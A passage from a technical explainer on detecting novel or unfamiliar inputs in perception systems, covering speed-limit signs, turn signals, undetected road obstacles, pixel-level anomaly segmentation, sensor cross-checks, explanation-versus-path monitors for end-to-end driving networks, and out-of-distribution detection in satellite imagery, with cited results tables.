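The list of legal limits can't catch a wrong value that is also legal. A car that shows 60 on a 40 mph road passes the check. The running example, a new 60 limit read as 80, would also pass in any country with 80 limits. Other plausibility rules could catch some of these errors, such as by flagging a 70 on a street mapped as residential, but they depend on the map being right. Someone also has to update the list when the law changes, or the filter will reject correct readings of a new limit.

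#### Why this is not evidence about new signs

The reports don't show that novel signs caused any of the errors in Thatcham's results, so the results can't be taken as a measure of how cars respond to unfamiliar signs. Speed assistance may combine the camera with stored map data, as Euro NCAP notes for the hybrid version of the MG ZS. A wrong limit can therefore come from an outdated map, a sign the camera missed or a known sign it misread. Al-Ani told Auto Express that the Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data were poorer, and with LED speed limit signs.

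Even some of the impossible values may come from real signs that the camera read correctly but applied to the wrong road, since 5 and 10 mph signs are common in British car parks and on private roads. Filtering out those values would be right, but an engineer who treated them as novel signs would look for the wrong fault.

Larger road tests are under way, but they too will contain few novel signs. According to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*, since 2026 its testers have driven each model over 2,000 km in at least three European countries to check the speed limits it displays. At an average of 60 km/h, that takes about 33 hours. At the rate assumed earlier of one novel sign every 50 hours, a whole test would include less than one on average. Such drives can show how often a car gets limits wrong and how often an alarm fires on familiar signs, but not how often the alarm detects novel ones.

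### Turn signals need a score over time

Unlike a traffic sign, which keeps the same design from frame to frame, a turn signal conveys its meaning by changing over time. *DeepSignals* (2019) therefore distinguishes whether a lamp is lit in one frame from its logical state, which remains "on" during the dark part of each flash. The system uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next, to classify a stream of cropped images of one vehicle as left turn, right turn, flashers, off or unknown. It must also determine which way the vehicle faces, since the left signal can appear on either side of the image.

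In this system, "unknown" means that something is blocking the view of the lamp. There is no label for a visible lamp of a new design, and the network might well classify it as "off". Using the "unknown" output to detect novelty would therefore mostly flag vehicles partly hidden behind other traffic.

#### Flashing

Suppose a lamp flashes 90 times a minute and is lit half the time, and a camera records it at 10 frames per second. Each flash gives three or four lit frames followed by three or four dark ones. In the dark frames, even a completely unfamiliar lamp may look like any other unlit lamp, in which case a novelty score computed from one of those frames alone cannot distinguish it.

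The earlier rule, which requires an alarm in four of five frames, could miss a new flashing lamp even if it scores as highly novel whenever it is lit. At most four of any five frames show the lamp lit, and often only three do. Averaging the scores has the same problem, because the dark frames pull the average down. It is better to score a stretch of video at least one full flash cycle long and to set the threshold on equally long stretches of known signals.

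#### Sequential patterns

With a light strip that fills from the middle outward, every single frame may look familiar. A half-lit strip resembles an ordinary lamp that another vehicle partly covers. Only the order of the frames is new, and a score can measure it by asking how well the network predicts the next frame:

$$s = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(o_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_{t-1})$$

Here $o_t$ is the appearance of the lamp in frame $t$, and $T$ is the number of frames. Suppose that, among known lamps, a dark lamp is fully lit in the next frame 29% of the time and half-lit 1% of the time. A jump to fully lit adds 1.2 to the sum, whereas a jump to half-lit adds 4.6. A passing obstruction could cause a single jump to half-lit, but a strip that makes this jump with every flash builds up strong evidence of novelty within a few seconds.

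False alarms would come from other things that change quickly. *An Attention-based Recurrent Convolutional Network for Vehicle Taillight Recognition* (2019) lists another vehicle's flashing light and a sudden change in reflected sunlight among the causes of its errors. Either could also produce an unusual sequence for an ordinary car.

#### Colour

Rear turn signals are amber in Europe, but in the United States they may be red, like brake lamps. A lit red lamp in a single frame can therefore mean that the car is braking or about to turn, and the rhythm of its flashing helps to distinguish the two. A single frame can also mislead because a bright lamp can overload the camera sensor and appear white, and low sun can make an unlit red lens look lit. Comparing the same lamp over several frames, both lit and dark, gives a better estimate of its colour.

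A lamp in a new colour, such as turquoise to show that a car is driving itself, could be easy to detect as novel if the network represents colour in enough detail. If the network has only learned to separate red, amber and white, it may assign turquoise to the nearest of these.

#### Testing an alarm for lamps

The traffic-sign results can't replace a test on lamps, because those experiments used still images. A test equivalent to withholding the 60 limit would remove every vehicle with a sequential light strip from the training video, retrain the network and measure how often the alarm fires for those vehicles. This requires labelling each lamp by design and tracking it through successive frames. *Patterns of Vehicle Lights* (2023) suggests annotated sequences of this kind as a future extension of vehicle-light datasets, partly to study changing light patterns. A collection of tail-light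 signals such as *TLD* (2024) could be a starting point if it includes enough vehicles of each design.

Lamp classifications are easier to check than sign classifications because the car can often observe what the other vehicle does next. If the vehicle ahead turns left a few seconds after the classifier reported "off", the software can save the video for someone to inspect. Many of these recordings will show drivers who didn't signal. But if the same model of car keeps appearing in them, the classifier probably can't recognize that model's lamp design.

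## Road objects that the detector never reports

A novelty score can be computed only for an object that reaches the classifier. If the object detector draws no box around a ladder that has fallen off a van, there is no label and no confidence to compare with a threshold. In *UNCOVER*, Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (2024) consider this more critical than a wrong label. A car that mistakes an unfamiliar obstacle for a vehicle may still plan a similar manoeuvre, but an undetected obstacle gives the planner no reason to brake.

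### How training turns unknown objects into background

Bunel, Guériau and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Open-set Object Detection for Autonomous Driving perception*, explain where Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, loses unknown objects. The first stage proposes boxes that might contain an object. During training, a candidate box counts as an object if its intersection over union (IoU) with a box drawn by a human labeller is above 70%, and as a non-object otherwise. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The second stage sorts the proposals into the known classes and a "background" class, which it learns from boxes that match no label.

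If the training images show wheelie bins but "bin" is not on the list of classes, the bins go unlabelled. The first stage then learns to treat a candidate box that fits a bin perfectly as a non-object, and the second stage learns to treat it as background. The detector learns to suppress bins and probably also things that look like them. On the road, it can lose the fallen ladder at either stage, since it deletes all background boxes before output.

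An engineer could try to recover the ladder by computing softmax confidence for the background boxes before the detector deletes them. But training rewarded the network for assigning unlabelled objects a high background probability. By this measure, a rubbish bin scored as 97% background looks as familiar as empty road. The network is confident because it correctly learned incomplete labels.

Incomplete labels distort test results too, because a detector that finds an unlabelled bin seems to have raised a false alarm. Schmarje and colleagues therefore count false alarms only on the road surface, where the annotation covers every pixel.

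There is no natural limit to what counts as an object, so labelling everything would not solve the problem. Bunel and colleagues ask, for example, whether a detector should report every nut on a wheel. They limit the task to things that move by their own decision, obstacles in the drivable area, and things that convey traffic rules. A ball therefore matters when it is crossing the road but not when it is on a balcony. Their detector, ADOS, re-examines the background boxes and estimates how much of the area just below each one is drivable ground. It reports a box as an unknown object if this share is above 40% and the box also looks enough like an object.

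### Finding objects of any class

Detectors need a measure of "objectness", meaning how likely a box is to contain an object of any kind. Many use the box's predicted overlap (IoU) with a labelled object, which gives higher scores to boxes that fit tightly. A detector may fit a box badly around something it has never seen, so a real object can get a low score.

UNCOVER, developed at Bosch and Kiel University, predicts occupancy instead. The training target is the share of the predicted box $b$ that labelled boxes $g_i$ cover:

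$$t_{\text{occ}} = \frac{|\,b \cap (g_1 \cup \dots \cup g_n)\,|}{|\,b\,|}$$

Suppose a predicted box of 100 pixels straddles two parked cars, covering 40 pixels of each car's 200-pixel box. Its IoU with either car is 40/260, or 0.15, but its occupancy is 0.8. The network learns that the features in this box belong to objects, even though the box fits neither car.

Schmarje and colleagues also added an "unknown" class and trained it on everyday photographs from other datasets, combined with road scenes. UNCOVER keeps the boxes that pass the usual confidence filter, then restores rejected boxes with high enough occupancy and labels them unknown. The table shows the share of novel objects found within the 100 highest-scoring unknown boxes per image, for three measures of objectness on the same base detector.

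| Novel objects | Built-in objectness | Predicted IoU | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (bins, bags, animals, trailers) | 13.2% | 11.7% | 15.7% |
| BDD100K (traffic signs and lights) | 39.4% | 39.3% | 39.4% |
| Fishyscapes (lost cargo) | 48.6% | 52.5% | 58.6% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 75.6% | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.8% |

Occupancy helps most with lost cargo. It makes no difference for the large, conspicuous anomalies in the last row. It still misses 84% of the novel objects in Cityscapes, many of which are small and partly hidden. UNCOVER processes about 26 images a second, so a car could use it while driving.

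Better objectness also causes more false detections of shadows and road markings, which can look like objects. To remove them, Schmarje and colleagues check how depth changes within each box. Depth changes steadily along a flat road but much less across the face of an object standing on it. On the lost-cargo images, this check removed a quarter of UNCOVER's false detections without losing any novel objects. It works mainly at close range, where a false detection is most likely to trigger emergency braking.

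### A score for every pixel

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, so it cannot leave an object out. An engineer can compute a novelty score at each pixel and look for regions where it is high. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that two familiar novelty scores, softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis distance, do badly at this. Both got less than 15 out of 100 on the two tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan, a standard benchmark, on a measure that combines missed objects and false detections.

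Newer methods do far better. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas et al., 2026) scores each pixel's novelty using density models of the known classes, fitted to features from two large pre-trained networks. SAM3, a general segmentation model, then groups pixels into objects so that each object gets a consistent score.

The table compares SAFe with UNO, an earlier method, on SegmentMeIfYouCan and on ISSU, a newer and larger benchmark. Average precision summarizes what share of the flagged pixels are anomalous as the threshold varies. FPR95 here is the share of normal pixels flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the anomalous ones.

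| Test | SAFe, average precision / FPR95 | UNO, average precision / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles on the road | 95.5% / 0.04% | 93.2% / 0.2% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies anywhere | 95.9% / 4.1% | 96.3% / 2.0% |
| ISSU, obstacles on the road | 85.8% / 4.8% | 49.1% / 90.5% |
| ISSU, anomalies anywhere | 28.7% / 20.4% | 37.2% / 92.4% |

The ISSU rows show results on its temporal subset for models trained on Cityscapes, so the test scenes come from a different source than the training scenes. UNO looks nearly perfect on the older benchmark but flags over 90% of normal pixels on the new one. SAFe does much better on obstacles, but its precision drops sharply for anomalies elsewhere in the scene. The older benchmark is also small, with only 100 test images in its anomaly track, according to *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025).

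A pixel-level score can also be high when the detector misses a whole object. In a scene with a trailer of 100,000 pixels and a brick of 500, a detector that finds only the trailer catches 99.5% of the anomalous pixels. When Delić and colleagues scored whole objects instead, SAFe's average precision on road obstacles was 41.7%. SAFe also takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card. A car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres in that time, so SAFe is more useful for sorting recorded video than for braking.

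*Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) tests a faster pixel-wise detector on images of small objects lying on the road, but the results depend heavily on which part of the image is scored. Within the road area, which is all the standard test includes, average precision was 87.5% and FPR95 was 1.8%. Over the full frame, average precision was 0.2% and FPR95 was 70.5%, because the model raised so many false alarms outside the road. Some of those false alarms may be real objects that have no class in the training data.

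A car could ignore alarms outside the road, but it would first have to locate the road, and a large obstacle may cause errors in the network that does this. The model reached 75 frames a second on a vehicle-type computer only with much smaller images. At that image size, a version trained for railways had an FPR95 of 37.4% on obstacles inserted into railway scenes.

Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when anomalies are rare. *ReinSeg* (2026) combines cameras with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Its test set has 87,499 anomalous points among 193,879,969, or about 45 per scan out of nearly 99,000. A detector that caught 95% of the anomalous points with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 42 anomalous points and 989 normal ones in an average scan. The detector would need to find clusters of flagged points before the car could act on them.

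### Checking the camera against lidar or radar

A lidar can detect that something is in the way without knowing what it is. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use this to supervise a learned driving system. A conventional algorithm groups laser returns into obstacles, and earlier work proved which obstacles it must find. At distance $x$, the guarantee covers any obstacle whose height $y$ satisfies

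$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of $k = 0.01$ and $b = 0.1$ metres, the guarantee covers a 70 cm crate from 60 metres away but a tyre lying flat, 20 cm high, only from 10 metres. A car braking hard from 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop, so it would have to drive more slowly for the guarantee to cover the tyre.

In the earlier version of this design, the safety layer stopped the car completely whenever the learned system missed an obstacle in the car's path. Bansal and colleagues instead report the missed obstacle to the learned system and request a new plan. The safety layer takes over only if that plan is also unsafe. This should reduce unnecessary stops, and the proof still holds under the stated conditions. Those conditions matter because lidar depends on reflected light, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous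 Vehicles* (2026) lists dark or absorptive materials that return too little light among the causes of lidar faults.

Radar can do a similar job. In *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan, 2026), the radar locates an obstacle and the camera only confirms that something is there. The software crops the matching part of the image and confirms the obstacle if at least 2.5% of the pixels lie on an edge. The check doesn't classify the object, so novel objects are at no disadvantage, and it takes about 0.1 milliseconds.

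On 317 hand-labelled image regions, this check confirmed 158 of 159 obstacles but also wrongly confirmed 80 of the 158 regions without one. A threshold of 8% cut the false confirmations to 24, but the check then missed 29 obstacles. In staged tests on a golf cart, the system braked in all 33 runs with a threat. It also braked in all three runs where objects stood safely beside the path, so the tests give little evidence that it can tell the two situations apart. The camera check also can't recover an obstacle that the radar missed.

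### Predicting that the detector has missed someone

Another option is a second network that learns when the detector fails. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built one in March 2026 for missed people. They label an image unsafe if the detector, YOLOv8, misses at least one person in it, and safe if it finds everyone. The predictor then works as follows:

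1. It takes YOLOv8's internal features at three scales, suited to small, medium and large objects, and combines them.
2. It runs the same image through DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from images without labels.
3. It lets the two sets of features interact and condenses each into 64 numbers.
4. It computes the cosine similarity between the two lists. Training pushes the similarity up for safe images and down for unsafe ones, so a low value raises an alarm.

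DINO's features may reflect a half-hidden person or a strange pose that YOLOv8's features do not. Zimmermann and colleagues used 64,115 photographs of people from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, for training and tuning, and 2,693 others for testing. They set the threshold so that 5% of safe images would raise an alarm. The table gives the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the images that raised no alarm.

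| Filter | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow and fog | Average of six changed styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour novelty score | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| Classifier on DINO features alone | 69.1% | 65.2% | 30.0% |
| Failure predictor | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the predictor cut the share of missed people in accepted images from 35.7% to 15.5%. The novelty score hardly helped, because a person can be hard to detect in a familiar scene. The predictor's advantage over the novelty score nearly disappeared in the last column, which includes cartoons, sketches and tattoos as well as bad weather. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% for both familiar and new visual conditions, but its results contradict this.

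The improvement on ordinary photographs comes only from rejecting images, since the predictor finds no additional people. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report how many images it rejects. A crowded image is more likely to contain at least one missed person, so part of the gain may come from rejecting crowded images. On a busy street, such a monitor could raise an alarm much of the time.

Missed people are also easier to find than fallen cargo, because people are a known class with thousands of labelled examples. To train the predictor for novel objects, an engineer would need images of novel objects that the detector had missed. The withheld-class tests used for signs could provide some. If the engineer removes bicycles from the detector's training data, every bicycle it then overlooks can serve as a training example for the predictor. The test would have to use a different withheld class,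 as with outlier exposure.

### Naming more objects

Some vision-language models, a family that includes CLIP, can detect objects that a user describes in words. Schmarje and colleagues asked language models to list things that might appear on a road, then gave the list to two of these detection models. Grounding DINO found 30.5% of the novel objects in Cityscapes and 74.0% of the lost cargo, compared with 15.7% and 58.6% for UNCOVER, but it was too slow for real-time use. YOLO-World was faster but found only 12.2% and 33.7%.

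Even with a longer list of names, the detector may not report an object that nobody thought to include. SAFe avoids this by naming what is normal instead. It prompts SAM3 to find "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and gives those pixels the lowest novelty score in the image. This removes many false alarms, but it could also make the system miss a tree that has fallen across the road, since a fallen tree is vegetation.

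*Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification* (Greer and Trivedi, 2024) uses CLIP to turn each whole scene into a list of numbers, groups similar scenes, and treats those that fit no group as novel. The method needs neither object names nor a detector's boxes, and language models can describe afterwards what sets a scene apart. It seems best suited to unusual situations such as a police officer directing traffic, but a ladder on an otherwise ordinary motorway might barely change the numbers.

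Even a correct label is not enough to determine what the car should do. A cardboard box may be empty or full of tiles, and swerving around an empty one could be more dangerous than driving over it. A deer on the verge requires a different response from a deer-shaped statue in a garden. The planner needs information about where the object is, whether it could move, and how bad a collision would be. An engineer who adds "ladder" to the detector's vocabulary therefore also has to give the planner a rule for ladders, or a cautious default for all objects that have no rule.

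### Networks that output a path

An end-to-end driving network plans a path from camera images and may never produce a list of objects. It has no class probabilities, so there is no confidence score to threshold. In the audit described earlier, Advani and colleagues found that the planned path can help predict errors, but they had to train their monitors on labelled failures.

Some newer networks also output a short explanation of the planned maneuver, which a monitor can compare with the path. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested this comparison on Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia. The model might write "nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane" and then output its path for the next 6.4 seconds. They collected 150 pairs of explanations and paths in a simulator built from recordings of real drives.

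People first judged whether the explanations were true to the scene, safe and coherent. Fifty of the 150 failed this check, and 43 of those made claims that the images did not support, such as citing a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. The judges accepted 61 of the 75 explanations for keeping to a lane, but only 16 of the 42 for changing lanes.

Yu and colleagues then tested monitors on the 100 acceptable explanations, 26 of which stated a manoeuvre that the path did not carry out. One monitor matched phrases to types of movement by fixed rules. The others asked an AI model to judge whether the text and the path agreed, given either the path's raw coordinates alone or those coordinates plus its position relative to the lane. Lane position matters because roads bend. In the trash-bin case, the car moved left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of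 it. Because the road curved right, the path still ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, so the raw coordinates seem to contradict "nudge left".

The table also includes two monitors that do not use the text. SelfOracle flags camera images that an autoencoder reconstructs badly, and the headway rule checks whether another road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds.

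| Monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms on matching pairs (of 74) | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Alarms on safe paths (of 91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, raw path | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with lane position | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| Jev 1.14, with lane position | 23 | 22 | 7 | 38 |
| SelfOracle | – | – | 3 | 16 |
| Headway rule | – | – | 4 | 33 |

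The best monitor is good at finding mismatches, but only 7 of its 25 alarms concerned an unsafe path. Many mismatches are harmless, for example when the car slows down instead of stopping. The detection rate is also very uncertain because there were only nine unsafe paths. The same monitor flagged 7 of 15 unsafe paths in a separate set from hazardous scenes.

Speed is another obstacle, because the driving model makes a new plan every tenth of a second. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which reasons in text before answering, took 3.75 seconds per check. Jev 1.14, which outputs only probabilities, took 0.10 seconds but raised far more false alarms. For one of the smaller judges, waiting for two mismatches in a row before raising an alarm increased the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

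A consistency check is also a poor safeguard when the network overlooks the fallen ladder. The network may write "keep lane, since the road ahead is clear" and plan a path straight over the ladder. The explanation and the path agree, so the monitor raises no alarm. Yu and colleagues avoided such cases by having people remove the false explanations first, which isn't possible while a car is driving.

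Detecting the ladder requires information from outside the network. The lidar check of Bansal and colleagues can provide it, because the check uses only the proposed action and a measurement of what stands in the way, and does not depend on how the driving system arrived at its plan. A ladder lying flat may still be too low for the check's guarantee to cover.

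## Satellite and aerial images

A land-cover classifier can mislabel a solar park just as a sign classifier can mislabel a new sign, but mapping usually leaves more time for checking than driving does. A person can look at a doubtful patch, compare it with last year's image or send someone to visit the place. The detector can therefore make some mistakes, as long as it produces a list of places that is short enough to check, with those that show something new near the top.

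*Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Huang and Hu, 2026) distinguishes scene classification, which gives a whole image one label such as "airport", from semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel. A correct scene label can omit something new, such as a small solar park in an image of farmland. Labelling every pixel avoids this, but each of the millions of pixels in an image could then raise a false alarm.

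No legend (the list of classes on a map) covers everything on the ground. Many legends have broad classes for whatever is left over. "Bare soil", for example, may include building sites, gravel pits and ploughed fields. Whether a solar park is novel therefore depends on the legend. It arguably fits a class called "built-up land", but it fits none of the classes if the legend divides built-up land into housing, factories and roads.

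Known classes also change in appearance. A wheat field is green in May, yellow in July and bare in October. Huang and Hu list season, weather, illumination and sensor differences among the causes of such changes, and note that farmland or a city can look quite different between regions. A novelty score that responds to any of these may be high across an entire image whose labels are still correct.

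Researchers have paid this field relatively little attention, according to the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025).

### Where a wrong label does harm

*An Advanced Dirichlet Prior Network for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing* (Gawlikowski, Saha and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples of how unreliable classifications could cause harm. After an earthquake, an unreliable damage map could lead to deaths by sending rescuers to the wrong site. A building detector trained in Europe could misjudge building density in Asia or Africa, and governments may base policy on the result. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) adds the example of search-and-rescue drones, which may have to process images on board, with no time for an analyst to check them.

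These scenarios are plausible, but neither paper documents a rescue that went wrong. The underlying drop in accuracy is easy to measure, though. Almansour and Tonguz trained three networks on RESISC45, a collection of aerial scenes, and tested them on the same classes in two other collections. On one of these, UC Merced, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%, so its error rate rose almost ninefold although no class was new. The accuracy of a larger network, the transformer ViT-B/16, fell from 98.8% to 91.5%.

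### Leaving out one class in Zurich

Wendl (2018), in *Novelty Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks Using Density Forests*, ran an early leave-class-out test on satellite images of Zurich. The 20 images date from August 2002 and are labelled with eight types of land cover. For each type, Wendl trained a segmentation network on ten images with that type labelled "background", then used five other images to measure how well various novelty scores separated the omitted type from the other seven.

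Some of the scores used the softmax probabilities. Three others used the 32 activations from just before the network's last layer, after principal component analysis had reduced them to between five and ten numbers. These three were a Gaussian mixture, a one-class support vector machine (which draws a boundary around the known data), and Wendl's own proposal, the density forest.

A density forest estimates how common a set of activations is among known pixels. It consists of several trees, each fitted to a random sample of the training pixels. To grow a tree, the algorithm splits the sample $S$ in two at some value of one of the numbers, choosing the split with the largest gain:

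$$\text{gain} = \log|\Lambda(S)| - \sum_{i \in \{\text{left},\,\text{right}\}} \frac{|S_i|}{|S|}\,\log|\Lambda(S_i)|$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of pixels in the sample, and $|\Lambda(S)|$ is the determinant of its covariance matrix, which measures how widely the pixels spread. The algorithm splits each half in the same way until the gain becomes too small or the tree reaches its maximum depth, then fits a bell curve to each remaining group. A new pixel follows the splits to one group. Its density is the height of that group's curve at the pixel's position, weighted by the group's share of the training pixels, and a low density means the pixel is novel.

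Suppose each pixel has only one value, and half the known pixels lie around 0 and half around 10, with a variance of 1 in each group. The variance of the whole sample is 26, so splitting it at 5 gains log 26, or about 3.3. A new pixel near 5 then lies five standard deviations from the centre of its group, where the group's bell curve is about 270,000 times lower than at its peak. A single bell curve fitted to all the pixels would peak at 5, so the new pixel would appear the most typical of all.

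The table gives the AUROC for each omitted type.

| Omitted type | Softmax confidence | Gaussian mixture | One-class support vector machine | Density forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Buildings | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Trees | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Grass | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Bare soil | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Water | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
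| Railways | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Swimming pools | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Margin, entropy and a simplified form of test-time dropout averaged 0.54 to 0.57, similar to softmax confidence. Wendl concludes that softmax scores are unsuitable for finding novelty in these images. For example, the network was more confident about swimming pools, which it had never learned, than about most of the known land cover.

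However, the advantage of the other three scores over softmax confidence comes almost entirely from the pools. Without pools, the averages are 0.60 for softmax confidence, 0.60 for the Gaussian mixture, 0.62 for the support vector machine and 0.59 for the density forest. Wendl also tuned the last three scores on validation images that included the omitted type and, for pools, on training images. This favored them, because softmax confidence has no settings to tune. The railway row is not very informative either, because even a network trained on all eight types almost never recognized railways.

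The density forest found some objects that the legend did not cover at all, such as what appears to be a running track around a football pitch. An analyst updating a legend would want to see this kind of object, but the AUROC figures cannot reflect it because they count only the omitted type as novel.

#### The opposite result on digits

On handwritten digits, with one digit omitted at a time, the ranking reversed. Softmax confidence, margin and entropy each averaged an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.75 for both the density forest and the support vector machine and 0.67 for the Gaussian mixture.

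Wendl offers several explanations. The digit network had 128 activations, which condensing reduced only to 30 to 40 numbers, and density estimates become less reliable as the number of dimensions grows. The digit classes are also simpler than "roads" or "buildings", and the networks labelled them with 99% accuracy, compared with an average of 84% in Zurich. If a network rarely gives known inputs low confidence, fewer of them will be mistaken for novel ones. In the Zurich images, softmax confidence was low mainly along the borders between land-cover types, and an image of a single digit has no such borders. No experiment tested these explanations separately.

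Feature-based scores also did better in later work on whole scenes. In *Nearest Neighbor Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, Dimitrić, Risojević and Simić (2023) found that nearest-neighbour distance convincingly outperformed softmax confidence.

### Torn between classes, or no evidence for any

Softmax can give equal shares for two quite different reasons. A patch may contain forest, scrub and grass in equal parts, or it may contain a solar park that resembles none of them. In their 2022 paper, Gawlikowski and colleagues separate these cases with a Dirichlet prior network, which turns each logit $z_k$ into a "concentration" $\alpha_k$ and adds up the concentrations to get the precision $\alpha_0$:

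$$\alpha_k = e^{z_k}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}$$

The shares $p_k$ are the softmax shares, and the logarithm of the precision is the energy score with the sign reversed. These logits are invented:

| Patch | Logits (forest, scrub, grass) | Confidence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | (6, 0, 0) | 0.995 | 405 |
| Equal parts of all three | (4, 4, 4) | 0.333 | 164 |
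| Solar park | (−3, −3, −3) | 0.333 | 0.15 |

Confidence is the same for the last two patches, but precision is about 1,100 times higher for the mixed one. The concentrations define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each set of shares is. High and equal concentrations mean that the true shares are almost certainly close to a third each. When all the concentrations are below 1, the distribution is concentrated at the extremes, so the patch could be nearly all forest, nearly all scrub or nearly all grass, with no evidence favouring any of the three.

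An ordinary classifier would not necessarily produce such logits, because the usual training loss ignores their overall size. Earlier Dirichlet prior networks trained for the distinction but often failed to make it. Nandy, Hsu and Lee, in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, point out that known inputs that could belong to several classes often looked the same to these networks as novel ones. They designed a loss to widen the gap, and Gawlikowski and colleagues adapted it for remote sensing. For a known image of class $y$ and for a training outlier, the losses are

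$$L_{\text{known}} = -\log p_y - \lambda_{\text{in}}\,r, \qquad L_{\text{outlier}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k - \lambda_{\text{out}}\,r$$

where $r$ is the average of the $K$ logits after a sigmoid function has squeezed each one into the range from 0 to 1. Without the terms in $r$, this would be ordinary outlier exposure. The weight $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ is 0.5, so training pushes the logits of known images up. The weight $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ is $1/K - 0.5$, which is negative for three or more classes, so training pushes the logits of outliers down. If the solar park were a training outlier, outlier exposure would treat logits of (4, 4, 4) and (−3, −3, −3) as equally good, since the shares are equal in both cases. The extra term makes the second set better by about 0.16.

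The network needs no change to its structure and only one pass per image, which matters for archives that cover whole continents. But training it requires outliers, which made up half of each batch.

#### Results on unseen classes

Gawlikowski and colleagues split each dataset's classes into known classes, outliers for training, and novel classes for testing. All the Dirichlet prior networks they compared had an AUROC above 0.9 on AID, which has 30 classes of aerial scenes, and at least 0.95 on UC Merced, which has 21 classes. On both datasets, the older versions did about as well as the one with the new loss. The evidential neural network, a related method that needs no outliers, did worse on both.

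The new loss helped more on So2Sat LCZ42. The satellite patches in this dataset are only 32 pixels wide, and its 17 classes, such as "open mid-rise" and "compact mid-rise", can look very similar. The loss's best AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.99 across the tests, while the other methods no longer separated known from novel patches.

These tests left out the hardest cases, new classes that resemble known ones. The split put all ten urban classes in one group, all six vegetation classes in another and water in a third. The top result came from a network trained to classify the urban classes, with vegetation as outliers, and then tested on detecting water. That result does not show whether the network could detect a new kind of housing. Masana and colleagues' grouped split similarly did not test look-alike signs.

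Testers can also make the task too easy by taking novel images from another collection. If those images are coarser than the known ones, a detector could pass the test by responding to blur. With UC Merced as the known data, Gawlikowski and colleagues detected the coarse LCZ42 patches far better than the AID scenes, whose resolution is closer to UC Merced's.

### A new region or a new sensor

Gawlikowski and colleagues also tested the network on familiar classes in unfamiliar parts of the world. They divided the cities in LCZ42 into three groups: mainly Europe and North America; China and Japan; and South America, Africa and the Middle East. They used one group for the known images, another for the outliers and the remaining one for testing. The new network and the one most similar to it gave the best results in almost all cases, but separation was poor when the known images came from China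 and Japan, the outliers from South America, Africa and the Middle East, and the test images from Europe and North America. Gawlikowski and colleagues think the outlier group was too varied for the network to learn a useful boundary.

To imitate a change of sensor, they trained the network on one colour channel, used another as outliers and tested on the third. Detection worked best when the training channel was blue, probably because red and green images resemble each other more than either resembles blue. This is a rather limited test of a sensor change, because real sensors also differ in resolution, noise and viewing angle.

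In the test by Almansour and Tonguz, an alarm that rejected every UC Merced image would discard more than five correct ResNet-18 labels for each wrong one. However, the scores barely detected the change to this dataset. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.724 and an FPR95 of 83%, which is poor under either definition. The Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC, 0.773, but took 3.7 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.2 for softmax confidence.

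Judging images in groups worked better. Almansour and Tonguz used standard statistical tests to compare the features of 16, 32 or 64 images at a time with those of a reference set. Detection generally improved with larger groups, and the Cramér–von Mises test was reliable even with 16 images. This suits remote sensing, because all the images from one flight share a camera and a season. An operator could first test the whole flight and, if the test finds a difference, recheck the threshold before interpreting alarms on individual images. The operator would also need to know how often the test finds a difference on ordinary flights.

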